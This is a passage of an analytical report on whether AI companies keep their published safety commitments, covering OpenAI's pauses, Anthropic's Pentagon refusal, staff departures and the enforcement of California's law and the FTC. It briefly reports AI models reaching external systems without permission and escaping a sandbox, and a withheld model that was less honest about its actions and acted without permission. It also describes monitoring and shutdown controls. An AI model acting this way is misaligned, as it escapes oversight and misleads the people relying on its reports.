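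The dispute also brought Anthropic some business, which may have made up for part of what the company lost. Soon after the refusal, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on new customers when it refused, while the threat to its government work was obvious.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon in February 2026 is probably the best example of an AI company accepting a loss to keep a published limit. It is less clear that Anthropic refused because its limits on military use were public. That same month it dropped its pause commitment, which was also public, and it could have revised either one. It may have kept only the military limits because it could do without the Pentagon more easily than it could stop developing new models for years. Its leaders had also stopped believing that a pause by one company would help, but apparently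 still believed in the military limits.

Anthropic's published terms may still have influenced its decision, because they let the company present its position as an existing policy and would have made a retreat easy to see. To find out, a researcher would need to know whether anyone at Anthropic wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms and, if so, what changed that person's mind.

### Did OpenAI's rules require it to stop?

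In the summer and early autumn of 2026, OpenAI found that models it was training or testing had repeatedly reached external computer systems without permission. It paused some of its work in response and also held back a new model.

If a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The table compares the framework with what OpenAI did.

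| Decision | What OpenAI stopped | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause after the Hugging Face hack | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for its latest models intended for release | A review of safeguards that were not working as expected |
| Restrictions on the Astra model from 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security controls | A halt if Astra was Critical and OpenAI had not yet specified adequate safeguards |
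| Pause in late September, ended on 1 October | One training run at first, then, from about 25 September, training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Adequate safeguards during development for any Critical model, and a review of safeguards that were not working as expected |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra withheld on 28 September | A launch planned for October | No release until OpenAI had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm |

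No rule in OpenAI's framework required the two-week pause in training. The framework ties its halt to a model's capability, and OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until September. Managers seem to have stopped the training because they needed to repair the systems it ran in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring.

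**The restrictions on Astra.** These restrictions are much more closely linked to a written rule. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

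That is only partly right. The framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and OpenAI did so. But it requires a halt only when a model has reached the Critical level, and then only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. By then, OpenAI had arguably met the condition for ending a halt.

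OpenAI therefore never had to stop all work on Astra. If it had rated the model Critical on 7 August, before defining the new requirements, the same rule would have been far more demanding. OpenAI both rated the model and wrote the requirements itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to do. Top management can reject that advice, though a board committee oversees these decisions.

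According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update was finished. The threshold still seems to have mattered, because it gave staff an agreed point at which to act, and the company announced its finding the day after reaching it.

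OpenAI explained its September pause by referring to its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When this proved false, OpenAI stopped the run concerned and then "decided to pause" similar work on its most capable models, according to the statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

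The word "decided" is consistent with OpenAI's public rules, which did not require a halt. The framework required adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development, which gave managers a good reason to stop, but when a safeguard failed, it called only for a review of whether the safeguards were sufficient. During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that safety documentation "should be required" before it continued any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it was still working on a framework to make this official. Employees may have been following an internal rule, but the public could not have held OpenAI to it.

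More detailed controls followed in November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now runs without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pause came before OpenAI published these controls, so they cannot explain it. They may still constrain the company later, because critics can now cite them if OpenAI neglects them.

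OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two kinds of safety test. It was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with a task without permission. Zeff wrote that OpenAI had abandoned the release and would concentrate on future models, but Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described the decision as a delay.

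Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a highly capable model until it has dealt with the risk that the model will cause severe harm by itself. But the framework sets no numerical limit on deception. Managers could probably have released the model with extra monitoring and argued that they had complied, so their judgement mattered at least as much as the framework's wording.

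### How much did the pauses cost?

OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much money or time it had lost. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) compared this to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates the amount because a cluster also does work that the estimate does not cover.

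Experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Losing time to rivals probably mattered more. OpenAI has since said that pausing its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company has a reason to emphasise such losses, because they make its caution look more impressive. But OpenAI very likely did lose something by holding back a model it planned to launch within weeks.

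During the August restrictions, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on products for customers. The September pause was broader but lasted only about six days, from around 25 September to 1 October. These decisions show that OpenAI would accept delays of weeks, much shorter than the years Anthropic feared a pause under its old policy could last.

### What else could explain these decisions?

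Technical need is a strong rival explanation for OpenAI's pauses. A company that cannot contain its models during training puts its own systems at risk as well as other people's, and the framework warns that a capable model could attack OpenAI's infrastructure. A model that misleads its users is also a worse product. But Anthropic, which had also disclosed incidents that summer, concluded that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Either OpenAI's systems had worse problems, or managers had some choice about whether to stop.

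**Fear of liability** could explain OpenAI's conduct better than Anthropic's. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices matched new legal requirements in California and the European Union. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so ignoring the Critical threshold could have caused OpenAI legal trouble. OpenAI also had to consider lawsuits and possible investigations. But California had not yet passed that law when Anthropic activated ASL-3, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's request led to litigation.

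Publicity may have influenced the timing of some announcements. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the White House accord. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes pressure from lawmakers and experts to slow down. Publicity explains the two-week pause less well. A company that mainly wanted credit would have had reason to announce the pause at the start, but OpenAI described it in detail only after it was over.

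Staff pressure may also have contributed to OpenAI's pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without it. But employees might have objected to the danger even if OpenAI had never published a promise.

The values of a company's leaders are the hardest explanation to separate from its commitments, because the same people often write the commitments and decide whether to keep them. When OpenAI announced its August measures, Sam Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety work. This shows that he saw a connection with earlier promises, or wanted others to see one, but not that he would have decided differently without them.

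Internal company records could help answer this question. OpenAI says in its framework that it will document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so some of this evidence should exist.

| Explanation | Internal evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Public commitment | Managers wanted to continue, and someone changed their decision by citing the published text |
| Leaders' values | Leaders insisted on the same limits in private before they published them, or where no published rule applied |
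| Fear of liability | Lawyers advised stopping, and the company stopped only the work that created a legal risk |
| Publicity or staff pressure | Managers discussed the likely reaction of investors, officials or employees before they discussed the danger |
| Technical need | Engineers asked to stop for repairs and would have done so whatever the company had promised |

Records might support several of these explanations at once. For example, an engineer might ask for a pause to fix a fault and win the argument by citing the framework, in which case the pause would have depended on both the fault and the framework.

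The scope of each decision also suggests why the company made it. A company acting because of a rule should take more precautions with the models the rule covers than with others that are about as dangerous. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision somewhat fits this pattern. The company applied the new safeguards to Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, though Sonnet 4 may also have been less dangerous. OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to all its cyber-related research as well as to Astra, and its two-week pause covered models it had not rated Critical, so it seems to have been responding more to the danger than to the wording of its promise.

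## Can staff, activists and reputation hold an AI company to its word?

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and which customers to refuse. Theorists of aspirational talk expect other people to limit these choices. Employees can cite the company's promise at work, campaigners can publicise a breach, and customers or investors can punish the company for it.

### Google's pledge not to build weapons

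In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and publish a policy against building warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

On 1 June a Google executive told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". He added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare.

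The protest ended Google's part in Maven before the pledge existed. The pledge may have had an effect that October, when Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked the government certifications that parts of the contract required, so it may have been unlikely to win anyway.

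Google did other military work while the pledge was in force. In December 2022 it was one of four companies to win a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. Employees still cited the principles, but with less success than the Maven protesters. According to *Time*, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter in May 2024 arguing that military contracts violated the principles. Google replied that it complied with its principles. It had also fired about 50 employees that spring after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

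On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out weapons.

Google did not restore the pledge, although staff objected on internal message boards and the union representing some Google workers criticised the company for not consulting them. That spring, the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to unionise, partly over military work.

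In July 2025 the Pentagon then gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. That December it made Google's Gemini the first model on a new AI platform for its staff. Neither contract would clearly have broken the old pledge, since drafting documents for soldiers is not building a weapon. In April 2026 The Information reported an agreement that is harder to reconcile with the pledge, because it let the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful purpose on classified work. More than 600 employees had asked Pichai that month to refuse such work.

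The pledge lasted more than six years, during which employees could quote it. It probably made some weapons work harder to propose inside Google, though only the company's records could confirm this. Employees had much less influence in 2025 than in 2018. Maven was a small contract that Google could drop without losing much money, but by 2025 Google's main rivals were all seeking military work. Google had also laid off about 12,000 people in 2023, which may have made the remaining staff more cautious.

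### What happens when safety staff leave?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon said the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to race, but did not call it fake.

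Antonin (2026) reports in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his shares. This made his warning more credible, because he gave up money to deliver it and no longer gained from Anthropic's success. His announcement drew more than 115 million views.

Earlier departures had attracted far less attention. Lambert argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that the Hugging Face hack and AI's advances in mathematics had already made the public receptive. If he is right, the same resignation a year earlier might have put almost no pressure on Anthropic.

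Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. A current employee could therefore strongly criticise the company. However, neither he nor Coxon accused Anthropic of breaking a particular promise, so managers could accept the criticism without changing any specific decision.

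David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is more directly relevant to its public commitments because he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches. He resigned in early October after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error.

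Robinson wondered whether he should have "stayed and fought", but he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening security and outside testing, and that it paused training or held back models when necessary.

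His account suggests that employees can lose influence without anyone silencing them. If a safety team spends all its time preparing the next launch, nobody is left to ask whether the launch fits the company's promises.

### Exit can strengthen or weaken a promise

A resignation can alert the public, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next risky decision. Suppose that 15 people on a safety team of 30 would oppose a dangerous launch. If ten of them resign and only two of their ten replacements would oppose it, the number of opponents falls from 15 to 7.

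Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match humans at most tasks. By August 2024, he said, only about 16 remained. He said the departures were not coordinated and described people "individually giving up".

Those who left included both leaders of the superalignment team. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, mostly on the oldest hardware, instead of the promised 20 percent. The leaders' departure left fewer people at OpenAI with a reason to demand the rest, though it did not cause the shortfall.

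Former staff can also apply pressure from outside the company. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that the public will not support limits on AI progress while it cannot see what happens inside AI companies. He wants the companies to report incidents and near misses, and to submit to independent checks of their safety frameworks. Someone who knows how an AI company works may be especially good at such checks, but can only carry them out if the company gives them access.

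In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urges more people to leave. He grants that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack, but thinks that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He invites researchers to join efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, so he has an interest in recruiting them, though he also gives them a way to continue their research.

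The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes a general call for staff to quit AI companies. He would prefer a worldwide pause but thinks it may never happen. In that case, he wants the companies in the lead to be ones that take the danger seriously and have good safety teams, so that they could stop just before building superintelligence and use the time their lead gives them for safety research. He argues that this time would be worth less if the most concerned researchers had already left.

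Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that resignations with public warnings obviously work. He expects reasonable efforts of this kind to help even without a worldwide pause, though he admits the effect is uncertain.

Alexander's plan depends on companies choosing to stop when the time comes. Staff who remain at Anthropic could cite its promise to delay while it has a significant lead, but only as long as managers leave that promise in place.

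Whether an employee should leave may depend on whether outsiders can see a breach. Former employees can criticise a company for openly dropping a promise as easily as current ones can. But if the company quietly cuts a safety test from a month to a week, the public may never find out unless someone inside notices and objects. A mass departure might still stop a company that cannot replace its staff, but the resignations of 2026 were too few to test this.

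### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Staff cannot hold a company to a promise if it can dismiss them for trying. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, including the Safety Advisory Group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

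The two sides gave very different explanations for the dismissals, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of the violations.

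Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

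The public cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the rules OpenAI says they broke. A company has good reason to protect security details, even from a trusted evaluator, but it could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish someone for telling an evaluator too much about the company's failures.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company. They also worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. The dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI was right about the violations. An employee who is unsure what is allowed may tell METR less, which would weaken the outside check even if OpenAI's promise stayed the same. Nobody has yet measured whether staff became more cautious.

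### The campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Activists have the clearest case against a company when they can compare the date it acted with the text of its promise. In the White House commitments of 2023, Google promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases", including the results of safety evaluations. In Seoul in 2024, it promised to be open about how it assessed risks and whether outsiders such as governments took part.

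Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests. Within days, Google gave free users access. Its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. She said Google had already tested the model for safety.

After criticism in the press, Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a more detailed one on 28 April. Neither the 2023 text nor the Seoul text set a deadline in days. But people using the model in the meantime had to rely on Google's word that it was safe.

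In August 2025, 60 members of the British Parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI, which had protested outside Google DeepMind's London office two months earlier, organised the letter. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say which outside bodies had tested each model and when.

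Google told *Time* that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It also said that it gave the institute the model only after the March release. The institute therefore could not have found a danger before the public had access to the model.

Google's later launches were better documented. It published a model card with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, and both a model card and a report under its safety framework when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November. The letter cannot explain the August model card, which was published before it. Earlier criticism might explain that card, as might new European rules, since Google had agreed to a code of practice that requires companies to report on the safety of their most capable models. A timetable would have made it easier for campaigners to identify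 the next late report, but Google's reply to the letter did not set one.

A campaign against OpenAI's restructuring got a firmer result. OpenAI had told the public for years that its non-profit controlled the company, but in December 2024 it proposed a structure that would have ended that control. Former employees, academics and charities objected. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in charge, after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Unlike Google's critics, OpenAI's critics had allies with legal power over the company's plan, which may have mattered more than the publicity.

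### Has breaking a safety promise hurt a company's reputation?

Very little research has measured whether AI companies lose users, recruits or investors when they break or weaken a safety promise. The available figures mostly concern other events or have obvious alternative explanations.

Users reacted most sharply after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. On 28 February, 295 percent more Americans deleted the ChatGPT app than on the day before, according to the data company Sensor Tower. That figure does not show how many users OpenAI lost. If one user in a thousand normally deleted the app each day, about four in a thousand would have done so that day, and some may have come back.

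Two years earlier, OpenAI had weakened a relevant promise without any visible reaction of this kind. In January 2024 it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million in November 2023 to 200 million the following August. Growth might have been even faster without the change, but any loss was too small to stand out. Users seem to have reacted far more to a public fight between two companies than to an edited policy.

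**Hiring.** The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped, but so may its growth, pay and products. The same comparison from after February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, would be more useful. OpenAI seems to have had no trouble recruiting after its safety staff left in 2024, when jobs there were still "highly sought after", according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

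**Investors.** Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 7 percent on 5 February 2025, the day after Google removed its weapons pledge. Alphabet had also just reported disappointing cloud revenue and announced plans to invest $75 billion that year, which are much more likely reasons for the fall than the removal of the pledge.

OpenAI raised money at a $157 billion valuation in October 2024, five months after it disbanded its superalignment team, and at $300 billion the following spring. Disbanding the team may have modestly lowered these valuations, with rapid sales growth hiding the effect, but it did not keep investors away.

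Researchers could do better by comparing companies' share prices on the day they revise a promise, as Jiang and colleagues did with missed emissions targets. That has been difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic have had no daily share price, and because companies often change a policy on the same day they release a model or publish results.

### What gives the pressure force?

Employees have the most power when many of them are prepared to leave together and the company cannot quickly replace them. The best example, though it did not involve a safety promise, came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The great majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within days. Platformer reports that most of the old board left and more business-minded members replaced them. Employees could have used the same power to enforce the superalignment promise,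 but far fewer were willing to risk their jobs for it.

Staff also need to be able to speak safely. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this condition within days of Vox exposing it. California's Senate Bill 53 now protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are neither, so the law may offer little help to an employee who tells them more than the company wants.

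Precise wording makes a broken promise easier to prove, so outsiders can act without knowing anyone's motives. Google could defend its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental, because its promises did not define a release or set a deadline. That excuse would not have worked if Google had promised a report on the day the public gained access. But precise wording does not make a promise harder to withdraw. Google's pledge on weapons was fairly clear, and the company removed it anyway.

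Customers can punish a company only if they have a better alternative. In February 2026, a ChatGPT user could switch in a few minutes to Claude, whose maker had just visibly kept its limits. A hospital that has built its records system around one model cannot switch so easily. Switching also achieves little if every leading company has weakened the same promise, as several have with promises to pause.

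## When does a voluntary promise become legally enforceable?

A court can sometimes order an AI company to keep its promises, which employees and customers cannot do. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, partly for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards.

A public safety commitment is rarely a contract, because the company makes it to everyone and nobody gives anything in return. It can still have legal force if a law requires the company to follow its own policy, if the promise misleads customers or investors, or if the company puts it into an agreement with the authorities.

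### California tells companies to follow their own rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) explains that the law's main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework does not have to include promises about other matters, such as labelling AI-made images.

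The law lists topics that the framework must cover, including how the company assesses dangerous abilities, reduces the risk and uses outside evaluators, but leaves the substance to the company. One developer could promise to consult a single expert for a day, and another could promise ten experts a month of access, and each would then have to do what it wrote. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and has government check the results.

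A large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its framework or if it makes a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance or about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.

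Companies may change their frameworks and must review them every year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that a "material modification" also requires an update. The statute requires the company to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new text "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". No official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. A company could apparently drop a rule on 1 March, release a model that the rule would have blocked on 2 March, and wait until 31 March to explain the change.

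SB 53 therefore penalises breaking a promise much more than rewriting it. In the earlier example, the expected cost was $200 million for secretly breaking a promise and $50 million for openly rewriting it. With a 50 percent chance of detection, a $1 million penalty would raise the expected cost of secretly breaking the promise only to $200.5 million. An official finding against the company might damage its reputation far more than the fine would, but that would only give the company another reason to rewrite the promise first.

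The law also did not cover the Hugging Face hack, the incident that worried people most in 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had no duty to report the hack to the state because the reporting rules mainly cover incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and exclude the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

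In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, the state's AI law, to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company began supporting the law only after the governor signed it. When it made the request, OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor such models if the change failed, although it could have promised to do so without a new law.

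### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar model and is due to take effect in January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies less freedom over what they promise. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

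The code also names four dangers that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company that follows the code cannot leave out one of these just because it is inconvenient to measure.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The disputes show how much compliance depends on a framework's wording.

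OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. In its safety report, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project argued that those safeguards should have included protections against misalignment, in case the model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put those protections in place.

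OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). According to the company's safety report, a model needed the extra protections only if it had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

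If OpenAI's framework required the protections for High cyber capability alone, OpenAI seems to have broken it. If the framework required them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the case depends on whether this model had it. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work.

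Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. The objection is reasonable because a company that can choose between two readings after building a model will be tempted to choose the less demanding one. Courts often interpret ambiguous contracts against whoever drafted them, but no court has decided whether to read safety frameworks the same way. Courts also have not decided whether a clarification in a model's safety report can count as a material modification of the framework, which would need its own published justification.

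The second dispute, in September, concerned missing risk tiers. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new legal requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories and give it a risk tier from one to three in each. The categories are the four dangers named in the European code, and each tier has its own safeguards.

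OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three safety reports gave a risk tier. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. That answer does not explain why the tiers are missing from its safety reports. OpenAI may have assigned them internally without publishing them, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. Anyone can check the reports for the tiers, while the February dispute depends on a technical judgement about autonomy.

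Even if OpenAI lost, the fine would be small. One violation for each of the three releases would cost at most $3 million. If a court counted all four missing tiers separately for each release, the maximum would be $12 million, or 0.004 percent of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation in 2025.

Critics made a related accusation after the Hugging Face hack. In July, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the models involved looked "awfully like" it had met the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has met that threshold.

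California had not announced a penalty over any of these allegations by early December 2026. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the lack of an announced penalty does not mean the state had rejected the allegations.

### When a safety claim deceives customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this ban, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

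Suppose an AI company advertises that it tests every model for cyber risks before release, but skips the tests for one model. The claim is false, and a bank that bought the model might well have relied on that claim. A statement like "We care deeply about safety" is much harder to challenge, and lawyers call such vague praise puffery.

A promise about future conduct is even harder to enforce. If a company says it will pause under certain conditions and later drops the promise, the original statement was not necessarily deceptive. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company never meant to pause, or kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. The law against deception could also apply to a company that falsely announced it had met the terms of the White House accord.

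The Federal Trade Commission's privacy cases show how enforcing Section 5 of the FTC Act can turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' control over their data. Facebook settled without paying a fine but accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Section 5 generally does not allow fines for a first offence, so a company may pay little in court for its early broken promises.

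In 2004 the FTC also acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, for an unfair practice. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, then changed its policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC would find it harder to make this case against an AI company that weakens its rules for future models, because the company's customers have usually not handed over anything comparable in reliance on the old rules.

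The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the investigation that summer. Curi (2026) then reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

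The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, according to the summary of Curi's article in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Together, these could let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what they did. A person familiar with the investigation said the FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. By early December, the FTC had not announced a case against either company.

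Deception law protects people who are misled by a company's claims, which leaves a gap when AI harms anyone else. A runaway model could steal records from a hospital that never read the developer's safety policy, let alone relied on it.

### What the states have done

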